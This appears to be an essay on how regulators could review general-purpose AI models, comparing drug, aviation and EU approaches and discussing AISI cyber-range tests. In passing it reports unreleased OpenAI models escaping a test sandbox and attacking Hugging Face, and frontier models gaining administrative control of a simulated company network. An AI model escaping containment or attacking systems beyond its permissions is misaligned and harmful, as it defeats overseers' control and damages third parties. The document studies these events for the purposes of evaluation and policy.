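This history is a strong argument against requiring a regulator to approve every use of a general-purpose AI model separately. That would repeat what happened with propranolol thousands of times. Approving even one extra use can take years. Tabarrok reports that the FDA approved the antiviral drug acyclovir in under ten months, then took nearly seven years to approve it for shingles. Objectors are right to resist any licence that works like this.

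Gieringer's remedy was to let companies sell any drug that carried clear warnings and leave the choice to patients. That has some appeal when the person who chooses is the person at risk. It does not work for a model that can break into networks, because a criminal can use the model to lock up the records of a hospital that never chose to use it.

### Aircraft and the limits of testing

Aviation regulators face an extreme version of the problem of incomplete testing, because the computers that fly an airliner must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to demonstrate that reliability by testing.

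The usual target for such systems is a probability of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion, for a mission of one to ten hours. Suppose the software handles *K* inputs an hour and has the same small chance *p* of failing on each. The probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is then

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

A flight-control system handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep the flight's risk of failure to one in a billion, *p* must be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Software that met this limit would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so a tester with one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. Running ten copies in parallel would reduce the wait to about 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years.

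Repairing faults as they appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli used the record of one experimental program to project how fast it would improve as programmers removed its bugs. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Aviation regulators therefore rely on design and analysis as well as tests. Engineers work out how each part could fail and what would follow, duplicate the parts whose failure would be fatal, and document how they wrote and checked the software. Regulators certify an airliner based on an argument that draws on all of this, because no test alone could show that it is safe enough.

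Butler and Finelli also warn against calculating reliability by assuming that failures are independent. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But nobody can show by experiment that failures are unrelated at such low rates. The same problem arises when AI developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then add a separate filter. If each stops 99 percent of attacks, the two together will stop 99.99 percent only if attacks that get past the model are no more likely than other attacks to get past the filter, and attackers look for attacks that get past both.

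One objection to the aviation precedent is that aircraft engineers can reason from physics and a long record of past failures, while nobody has a comparable theory of deep learning, as Stanovsky and colleagues argued. An AI model's design therefore provides much less evidence than an aircraft's, so authorisation depends more on tests.

However, not every decision about AI requires a failure rate as low as aviation's. If a tester draws requests at random from real use and sees no failure in *n* of them, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand therefore takes three thousand requests without a failure, and a claim of fewer than one in a billion takes three billion. The smaller test is quick to run because many copies of a model can run at once, although somebody still has to judge whether each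 answer was acceptable. Neither figure applies to an attacker's requests, because they are not random.

*Certified Safe* bases its scheme for AI on the FAA's procedure for approving new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model above a high threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator would write a "certification basis", a list of requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating how the developer could deploy it and which safety measures had to continue afterwards. Because the scheme starts before training, it could in principle have covered the unreleased OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face.

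The objection arises again in one of the five challenges the proposal names. The list of requirements has to be specific, demonstrable and "comprehensive", so that meeting it guarantees that the model is ready. An aviation regulator can come close to a comprehensive list because it can draw on a century of accidents. An AI regulator could write one for a narrow question, such as whether a model can take over a defended network, but not for everything that might go wrong.

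### Whether AI meets the conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine the comparison with drugs more carefully than most people on either side. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. They stress that approval regulation combines compulsory testing with the power to refuse, and that each strengthens the other. A firm tests more thoroughly when a regulator can refuse its product, and a firm with more products on the way has a reason to stay on good terms with that regulator.

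They argue that such a regime works for drugs because certain conditions hold. The table compares those conditions with their account of frontier AI in 2024 and with what has happened since.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI in 2024 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators can tell what the product is | A molecule, which the firm registers before human trials | Others can alter a model, and it is unclear when it becomes a new one | Partly met: the NSA is to classify models by their cyber abilities, but altered versions remain a problem |
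| Regulators know who makes it | Firms register and seek patents | The leading developers are well known, those who build on their models less so | Much the same |
| Tests measure known risks | Decades of data on harms such as liver damage | Few agreed measures, and many unknown harms | Met best for hacking, where testers can count the flaws a model finds |
| Regulators can see the tests | Trials are hard to hide | Developers share little and document it unevenly | Partly met: some developers give the government early access, but by choice |
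| Regulators can see development and stop violations | Insurers, doctors and drug police all help | Large training runs may be detectable, but work abroad is out of reach | Mixed: Washington made Anthropic withdraw models, but nobody outside OpenAI was watching the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack |

Carpenter and Ezell thought the two most serious obstacles were enforcing the rules and the lack of well-established signs of catastrophic risk. The second is close to the critics' objection. Carpenter and Ezell concede that even for drugs "in theory the set of things that could go wrong is infinite". In practice, doctors have learned where to look. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate how likely it is. A drug regulator doesn't need a complete list of harms because it has a good partial one and can use large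 trials to quantify the harms on it.

AI had no such list in 2024. Testers were likely to look for dangers that people had already imagined, as bank supervisors did before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests left out a severe enough fall in house prices. Since then, testing has changed most for hacking. A tester can now define the event, watch a model bring it about and count how often it succeeds. That makes hacking more like liver damage than the unknown harms that worried Carpenter and Ezell. Testing has not changed in this way for harms that build up slowly over many conversations, or that depend on tools nobody has made yet.

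They also warn against reading their argument as proof that approval cannot work. The federal drug law of 1906 let the government act against a medicine only once it was on sale. As pharmacology and the statistics of clinical trials improved, Congress added the power to refuse a medicine in 1938 and, in 1962, the requirement to show that it works. Regulation therefore helped create some of the conditions in the table. For example, the FDA can easily see drug trials because the law makes companies register them.

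That history supports starting with light duties, such as registering models and reporting test results, and adding a power to refuse authorisation as the tests improve. But drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe might come before regulators had learned enough to prevent it. A legislator who shares that worry could give a regulator power over the few dangers it can already measure, without waiting for ways to measure the rest.

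### Four standards for an AI model

The objection completely defeats Hassett's standard of "proven safe". A law that required such proof would amount to a ban unless officials quietly applied a weaker standard.

Hassett was also wrong to say that this is how the FDA treats drugs, because its approval process reduces the risk from new medicines without removing it. The agency became known for delaying approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies worldwide. Yet Gieringer notes that 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reproduce the damage, and thinks the agency might have approved the drug if reports from Europe had not arrived first. In the 1960s, about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere died after overusing a strong type of asthma inhaler. Wardell and a colleague judged that tests before sale could not reliably have caught that danger.

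California's legislature considered two weaker standards in 2024, in the bill SB 1047. Early versions required a developer to give "reasonable assurance", which the bill said did not mean certainty, that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. After developers and investors objected, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed in August to replace the phrase with a duty to take "reasonable care". Under both versions, developers would have judged their own models, and the attorney general could have sued developers that broke the law, but no state agency would have had the power to refuse a release.

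The change of wording mattered because the two phrases describe different things. Reasonable assurance is a claim about the model, that the evidence makes serious harm unlikely. The more open-ended the harms are, the more the objection weakens that claim. SB 1047 named a few harms, including mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, and testers can look for the abilities needed to cause those. But it also covered other harms of comparable severity, which nobody could list, and it held developers responsible for versions of their models that others had altered.

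Reasonable care means that the developer did what a careful company would have done. A developer can do that without foreseeing every use, so the objection has little force against this standard. But the standard offers weaker protection, because a careful company can still build a dangerous model and courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen. It is therefore least useful against the unlisted harms that worry people on both sides. Courts also usually apply it after someone has been hurt. A reviewer could apply it before release by checking whether the developer had run the tests that a careful company would run, but a pass would be stronger evidence that the company had been careful than that the model was safe.

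Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. These objections, which are the arguments from context and from unlisted harms, would have applied under either wording.

A fourth possibility is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Britain made operators of offshore oil and gas platforms submit safety cases after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain what could go wrong and why its precautions are adequate, and the regulator looks for weaknesses in the explanation.

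Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Its safety case might claim that, for the next six months and on the company's own servers, the model will give criminals little help that they could not get elsewhere. To support this, the developer would have to defend several narrower claims:

- Staff check who customers are before giving them the model's full hacking abilities.
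- On ordinary accounts, safeguards stop even skilled attackers from using those abilities.
- Thieves are very unlikely to be able to copy the model.
- If somebody misuses it anyway, the company will notice and cut them off within hours.

Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a report from outside testers who attacked the safeguards or the results of a drill with staged misuse. If the testers get past the safeguards in an afternoon, the second claim fails, and the developer has to repair them or offer the model to fewer people. A much weaker model would need a much shorter argument, because the developer could show that it fails at hacking even when experts try to get the best performance from it.

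The argument from endless uses still has some force here, because a safety case covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include, and a reviewer cannot check that the list is complete. The reviewer can ask how the developer looked for dangers, and can approve the model only for the setting in the safety case, so that a new setting requires a new safety case. This limits the damage from an incomplete list as long as the developer controls the setting. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gives up that control. Anyone can then run the model anywhere, alter it and remove its safeguards, so the safety case would have to hold for whatever people might do with it. The objection therefore applies to such a release with nearly all its original force.

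## Choosing what the review certifies

Once a regulator has decided how much evidence it wants, it must also decide what the evidence should show. It could certify a model for a list of uses, or certify that the model cannot help anyone cause any of a few severe kinds of harm. It could certify the model's general competence in a field, much as a licence does for a doctor. Or it could focus mainly on the developer and certify how it finds and handles risks.

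| What the reviewer certifies | The question the reviewer answers | Closest existing rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | Does the system do this job well enough? | The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses |
| Severe hazards | Could the model help to cause one of a few disasters? | The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk |
| General competence | Does the system perform as well as a qualified person across a field? | The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 |
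| Safety process | Does the developer look for dangers and act on what it finds? | Parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models |

The argument from endless uses is strongest against a certificate for listed uses and weakest against a certificate for the developer's process. But the public also learns the least about the model from a process certificate.

### Listed uses

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would have regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose. The proposal banned a few practices and listed "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers and helping to run water or electricity supplies. Anyone selling a system for a listed use would have had to manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep records, let people oversee it and show that it was accurate enough. For most of these uses, sellers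 would have checked their own compliance without an outside body.

Certifying a use produces very direct evidence, as with the bank's lending tool. The tester needs data similar to those used in the job, a measure of success and some knowledge of who will act on the result.

The 2021 proposal had no category for a model without a specific purpose. If a customer used such a model to sort job applications, it was unclear whether the maker had any duties, because the maker had not intended it for recruitment. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the negotiations among national governments, proposed excluding general-purpose systems from the law unless somebody gave them a purpose that the law covered.

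Software companies liked that approach. They argued that the maker of a general-purpose system could not foresee what customers would do with it, so the duties should fall on whoever chose the risky use. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use its abilities in high-risk ways. The companies were largely right about what a maker can foresee, but a customer who takes on the duties may know very little about how the maker trained the model or where it tends to fail.

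In December 2022 the governments agreed on a position that put some duties on makers whose systems might be used in high-risk ways, but exempted any maker that, in good faith, ruled out all such uses in its instructions. A maker could therefore have avoided the review by adding a sentence to the instructions, and customers who didn't read them could still have used the system in high-risk ways. Any scheme that certifies only declared uses rewards makers for declaring as few as possible.

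By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and leaving such models out had become hard to defend. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy were still resisting in November 2023, preferring codes of conduct. The compromise reached that December kept the list of high-risk uses and added a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

The newer chapter has come into force first. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 delayed the duties for most high-risk uses until 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. So for more than a year the EU will enforce its rules on models without most of the law's original rules on uses.

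### A short list of severe hazards

The final law defines a general-purpose model by the wide range of tasks it can do, so the definition doesn't depend on a declared purpose. The developer of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

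Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". This means a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, with serious effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

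where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A model with 400 billion values and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well over the line.

A regulator can learn little about any particular harm from computing power, as Wang and colleagues objected, but the EU uses its computing threshold only to decide who has to investigate. The Commission can add a smaller model to the group, and a developer can argue that its large model should be left out. The developer of a model in the group must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering.

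"Society as a whole" is a very large thing to protect, and a developer that had to rule out every serious effect on it would face the original objection in full. A code of practice published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply, makes the task more manageable. It names four risks that signatories must always examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
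- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Signatories also have to look for systemic risks beyond those listed. Each developer decides in advance what level of risk it considers unacceptable and explains its reasoning in a report to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models.

This kind of certificate covers every use in which the same dangerous ability matters, including uses nobody has thought of yet. The evidence comes from capability evaluations. If a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the developer also needs evidence about safeguards and security, as in a safety case.

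The certificate doesn't cover most of the ways AI disappoints people. A model that can't help with hacking or biology may still invent a court case or give bad advice about a tax return. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would probably have passed tests for weapons and cyberattacks, and reviewers would have caught it only if they defined "manipulation" broadly. The list of hazards may also leave out a severe one that nobody has thought to include.

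#### Europe's powers in late 2026

The duties on model developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

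The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This was the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

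The Commission has few people to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

A developer does not need the Commission's authorisation to release a model in Europe, and the Commission's strongest powers are to intervene. The EU therefore offers objectors an example of compulsory review of severe hazards that does not require a regulator to approve every release. After four months, it is hard to tell whether it works.

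### General competence

Just as reviewers cannot test a general-purpose AI model on every use, medical schools cannot examine a student on every patient the student will treat. Examiners test a sample of cases, senior doctors supervise the student's early work, and a medical board then grants a licence to practise.

In August 2026 the FDA suggested adapting this approach to medical devices that use generative AI. In its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it asks for comments on how to assess such devices before and after sale. Regulators have usually checked medical software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The FDA doubts that this is practical for these devices because the range of both may be too large (Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). It also acknowledges that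 "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026).

This is very nearly the objectors' premise, and it comes from the FDA, the agency whose methods they most dislike. The agency concluded from it that such devices may need a different kind of examination.

#### How much a mistake would matter

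The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each function by how independently the software acts and how badly a wrong output could harm someone who relies on it. The least independent software gives information without suggesting what to do, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease. At the next level it directs somebody towards an action, then it takes actions under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts alone.

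Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, gives some of the agency's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). When software only gives advice, the risk is low if it suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash and high if it advises on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department. Among systems that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower in risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

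A device's position on the scale can shift with the user. A patient may be less able than a doctor to spot a bad answer, and a generalist less able than a specialist, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. A conversation can also begin with general information and gradually become more directive. Adding "talk to your doctor" at the end does not move the device down the scale.

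These axes would help with AI well beyond medicine. A regulator doesn't have to list everything people might ask of a system before judging how freely it acts and how harmful its worst likely mistake would be. The regulator does need to know roughly where the system will be used, and a model alone doesn't provide that information.

#### The examination

The first part of the assessment would be benchmarking, meaning standard tests done without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which the maker of a device would use those that suit its purpose and risk:

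| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Sends urgent cases to a human in time, without sending everyone |
| Safety | Staying within its role | Resists manipulation, but does not refuse proper requests |
| Safety | Knowing its limits | Avoids false confidence when the evidence is disputed or old |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Follows current guidelines and notices dangerous drug combinations |
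| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Asks useful follow-up questions and doesn't settle on a diagnosis too soon |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Calculates doses correctly and questions implausible readings |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Explains things clearly, without pressure |
| Generalisability | Reliability | Gives consistent answers when testers repeat, reword or reorder a question |
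| Generalisability | Different groups of patients | Works across ages, dialects and levels of literacy |
| Agents | Acting safely | Plans within limits, notices failed tools and checks with a human before irreversible steps |

The last element applies only to systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Several of the others would apply to an AI lawyer or accountant with little change.

The second part is clinical confirmation, which checks how the device performs in something closer to ordinary care. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post by a medical device specialist, names five approaches:

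- In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on information from past patients.
- In a shadow deployment, the device works alongside clinicians on live cases, but its answers do not affect anyone's care.
- In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients, as they do in medical school examinations.
- In clinician adjudication, qualified clinicians judge the device's work on real cases.
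- In a prospective study, the maker recruits patients and follows what happens to them.

The approaches run roughly from least to most demanding, and a low-risk device might never need the last one. The FDA suggests judging whether a device is good enough by comparing it with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", as quoted by Digital Health Insights. This standard is more useful than perfection. The agency also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care.

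#### What an examination can miss

An exam tests only a small part of a job. Exams work for doctors because abilities tend to go together in people, and because medical schools have a long record of how their graduates turn out. A student who can explain how kidneys handle a drug can nearly always add up a column of figures. Nobody can assume that a language model's abilities go together in the same way. According to Digital Health Insights, an early version of ChatGPT got a passing score on the US medical licensing exam, but hospitals did not treat that as grounds for putting it in charge of patients. The transfer argument applies here too, and it explains why the FDA would confirm benchmark results in realistic conditions.

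The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objects to testing for competence. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to test specific tasks under the conditions of a device's intended use. The Chamber worries that a pass would imply "human-like or generalized competence", which is a reasonable concern, since patients could easily take a pass to mean more than it does. But the two sides disagree less about the tests than about what a pass would mean, because the tasks the Chamber would test include gathering information and recognising when a case needs escalation, both of which are on the FDA's list.

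Lenz has a more basic complaint, that the FDA has not explained how to write a specification for a device whose outputs vary. Engineers normally derive a device's pass mark from a specification of what it should do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency does not say how much evidence each part of the risk grid would require.

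The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's lawyers think formal guidance could be months or years away. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. One of the FDA's questions is whether regulators could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

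The FDA would assess the finished device "and not the foundation model standing alone", as Eglovitch quotes it, and this is the most important limit for the argument about general-purpose models. The foundation model is the general-purpose model inside the device, which also includes instructions, filters, medical databases and a user interface. Any of these can change how well the device works. A company could not get GPT-6 certified as medically competent and then sell it for any medical purpose it liked. Model developers could volunteer confidential information for the FDA to keep in a "master file", which device makers could then cite, but filing it would not authorise the model for any use.

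Some doctors would go further and license clinical AI much as states license physicians. Eric Bressman and colleagues propose a federal digital licensing board, according to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*. Such a licence would suit a model that reads scans, doses drugs and counsels patients, because no narrow label covers all those uses. But it would still cover only medicine, and nobody has written a convincing examination for competence in every field.

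The FDA has little experience with this. It has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, but apparently none that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Innolitics points to a possible exception called UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Even if UpDoc counts as a generative device, its language model only handles the conversation with the patient, while a fixed protocol determines the medical content.

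### The developer's safety process

A reviewer can also examine the company instead of the product. The EU's code of practice requires some of this. The European Commission's analysis *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains that a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance that the system works. The developer must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

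The evidence consists of records, interviews and spot checks. A reviewer might ask who can delay a launch and whether that person ever has. They might pick three warnings from last year's test reports and trace what happened to each. A competent reviewer ought to notice if a company has a good written policy but its safety team cannot get computing time to run the tests.

A process review can cover uses that nobody has listed, because the reviewer asks how the company would notice a new use and respond to it. It can also cover what happens before release. A reviewer could have asked OpenAI, before the attack on Hugging Face, how strong its sandbox was and who was monitoring it. Certificates for uses or competence would have been irrelevant to that incident, and a hazard test was already under way when the models got out of the sandbox.

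The weakness is that a reviewer may approve the paperwork of a company that makes a dangerous product. For years, the German certification body TÜV Rheinland audited the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, but it had no general duty to test the implants. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company had been filling them with cheap industrial silicone, which it hid before the auditors' announced visits.

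Even if the company is honest, a certificate of its process has the same limit as the standard of reasonable care, so a regulator still needs some evidence about the model.

The FDA's experience in the United States suggests a legal obstacle as well. In 2017 the agency began a pilot scheme for medical software that assessed whether developers had a "robust culture" of quality. It hoped to give trusted developers a lighter review of each product. In 2022 it concluded that such a scheme would need new legislation, because existing law required it to judge devices rather than developers.

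### An office assistant at a water plant

Suppose a developer releases a model as an office assistant that drafts emails, summarises meetings and tidies spreadsheets. A year later an engineer at a European water company connects it to the control room of a treatment plant. Sensors there raise an alarm when a pump stops, a tank runs low or the chlorine level drifts out of range. A single fault can set off dozens of alarms within minutes, so the engineer has the model put the most urgent ones at the top of the screen.

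One night a dip in the power supply stops several pumps and the equipment that adds chlorine. The pumps send a stream of messages in capital letters, and the model ranks these first and the low-chlorine alarm eleventh. By the time the operators have worked down the list to the chlorine alarm, poorly disinfected water has left the plant.

If the reviewer had certified the model for *listed uses*, the tests before release would have covered emails and spreadsheets and, as the objectors predict, produced no evidence about alarms. But water supply is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the law's explanatory text mentions systems that monitor water pressure. A company that turns an ordinary AI system to a high-risk purpose takes over the maker's duties, so the water company would have had to test the tool before relying on it. The obvious test is to replay the alarms from past faults and check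 where the model puts the one that mattered. That test would have had a good chance of exposing the mistake.

That protection has gaps. The duties will not apply until December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The company might also claim an exemption for systems that only prepare material for a human decision. The claim would be weak, because the ranking strongly affects what an operator looks at first, but the company would make the initial judgement itself. The AI Office has sole oversight of systems that a developer builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, so it would oversee the office assistant. But a national regulator would probably oversee the alarm tool, and it might never have seen the evidence about the model.

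A review of *severe hazards* would have tested whether the model could help somebody break into the plant's controls. Every water company should want to know that, but the answer would not have helped here. The accident happened because the model couldn't rank alarms well, which hazard tests don't measure. A weaker model might have passed those tests more easily and ranked the alarms even worse.

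A review of *general competence* would have come closer before release. A test for office assistants could include finding the one urgent message in a crowded inbox. Testers could shuffle the messages, or put the trivial ones in capitals, and see whether the ranking changed. A bad result would have warned the engineer, but a good one would have meant less, because the test doesn't show whether the model knows that chlorine matters more than a spare pump.

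The FDA's approach would produce much better evidence if a regulator applied it to the finished alarm tool. American states already require water-treatment operators to hold certificates, earned partly by examination, so there is a qualified human to compare it with. The company could run the tool in the background for three months while the operators used their old screen, and then have experienced operators judge both. But somebody would first have to submit the tool for review as a product for ranking alarms, and the reviewer would then be certifying a listed use again, though with better tests.

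A review of the *developer's process* would not have measured alarm ranking. It might have ensured that the developer told business customers what it had not tested and had a way to learn about unusual uses. The water company's process mattered more. Many industrial plants require a second engineer to approve any change to a control system, and that engineer might well have asked for a trial.

So none of the four reviews would have produced direct evidence about the alarms before the developer released the model, and the objectors are right that a longer review at that stage would hardly have helped. But they would be wrong to conclude that the use was impossible to review. Although the developer did not foresee it, the water company knew what it wanted the model to do and had the old alarm records to test it with.

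A legislator can use that difference to decide when each kind of review should happen. Tests for severe hazards should happen before release, since a criminal will not report a new use. An organisation that gives a model a job should test how well the model does it when assigning the job. Review of the developer's process should start early in development, because the model may do harm before it has any users.

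This division works less well when nobody makes a formal decision to use the model. An operator on a night shift might copy forty alarms into the office assistant and ask which to deal with first. No engineer has installed anything, and the company may not know. The only evidence that could help the operator is what the developer gathered before release about how the model handles urgent and unfamiliar requests, and whether its answers make clear that it lacks information about the plant.

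## Gathering evidence about uses nobody has listed

Developers can gather evidence that bears on uses none of them would have listed, such as the night-shift operator's question about forty alarms. Some abilities, such as telling an urgent message from a loud one, matter in thousands of uses, and testers can measure them. Testers can also search for bad behaviour without deciding in advance what it will look like. Anyone with a random sample of real conversations can estimate how much the sample has missed.

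### Testing abilities instead of uses

The ability to find and exploit software flaws could help a thief empty a bank account or a teenager cheat at a video game. If a capability evaluation finds that a model lacks this ability, it rules out both uses and every other use that depends on it. If the model has the ability, the tester learns less about any single use, because the use may require something else that the model lacks, but the tester does know that the whole class of uses needs attention.

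Measuring a model's abilities provides evidence about unlisted uses only if those abilities are scarce and testers measure the most the model can do. Almost any model can write a plausible email, so reviewers learn nothing about phishing by measuring that ability. A model that refuses to hack may still be able to, so testers switch off its safeguards, give it tools and let it work for a long time.

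The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used two kinds of hacking test, one of which consists of separate puzzles. AISI reported that no model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of them a year later. But each puzzle tests a single skill, and a real attacker has to chain together dozens of steps across many machines.

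AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, whole simulated networks for a model to attack. One called The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. However, AISI had planted a route through that network for the models to find, and its early ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools.

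### A test on a simulated company network

In December 2026 AISI published the results of a harder test, called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test was meant to show whether a model could find a route through a professionally designed network where nobody had planted one.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The company's offices, IT managers and researchers have separate systems of accounts and permissions. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and software monitors each machine for attacks.

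Each model started from a computer on the network, with no internet access and no password for any of the company's accounts. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no other guidance.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
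| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines reported that run's time, rounded to five hours, as the time the model needed. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are enough to establish that the model has the ability. If its true success rate on this network were below about 78 percent, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than one time in twenty.

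The test conditions limit what readers can infer from the result about an attack on a real company, and while some make the attack easier than it would be in practice, others make it harder.

| Condition | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | The result measures ability, not what a member of the public could get the released model to do |
| No security team was watching | Made the attack easier, and left open whether the models could avoid detection |
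| A wrongly configured router let the models reach protected internal systems from the start | Made the attack easier, since the models did not have to break in from outside first |
| Some Windows protections for stored passwords were off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Probably made the attack easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Gave the models fewer ways in, but also less to search |
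| No human expert guided the models | Probably made the attack harder |

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted by Thesis9. This fairly describes the models' abilities, since a bigger budget or a skilled human partner could get more out of them. But it doesn't mean a real, well-guarded company would be at least as easy to break into. The next version of the test will separately measure how well models break in from outside and how well they move around once inside.

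Within those limits, AISI learned something about a very large number of possible crimes without listing any of them. Its staff had planted no route, so they did not know in advance how a model might succeed and could not have written its methods into a checklist. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Testers who set a goal and leave the method open can discover methods they never imagined.

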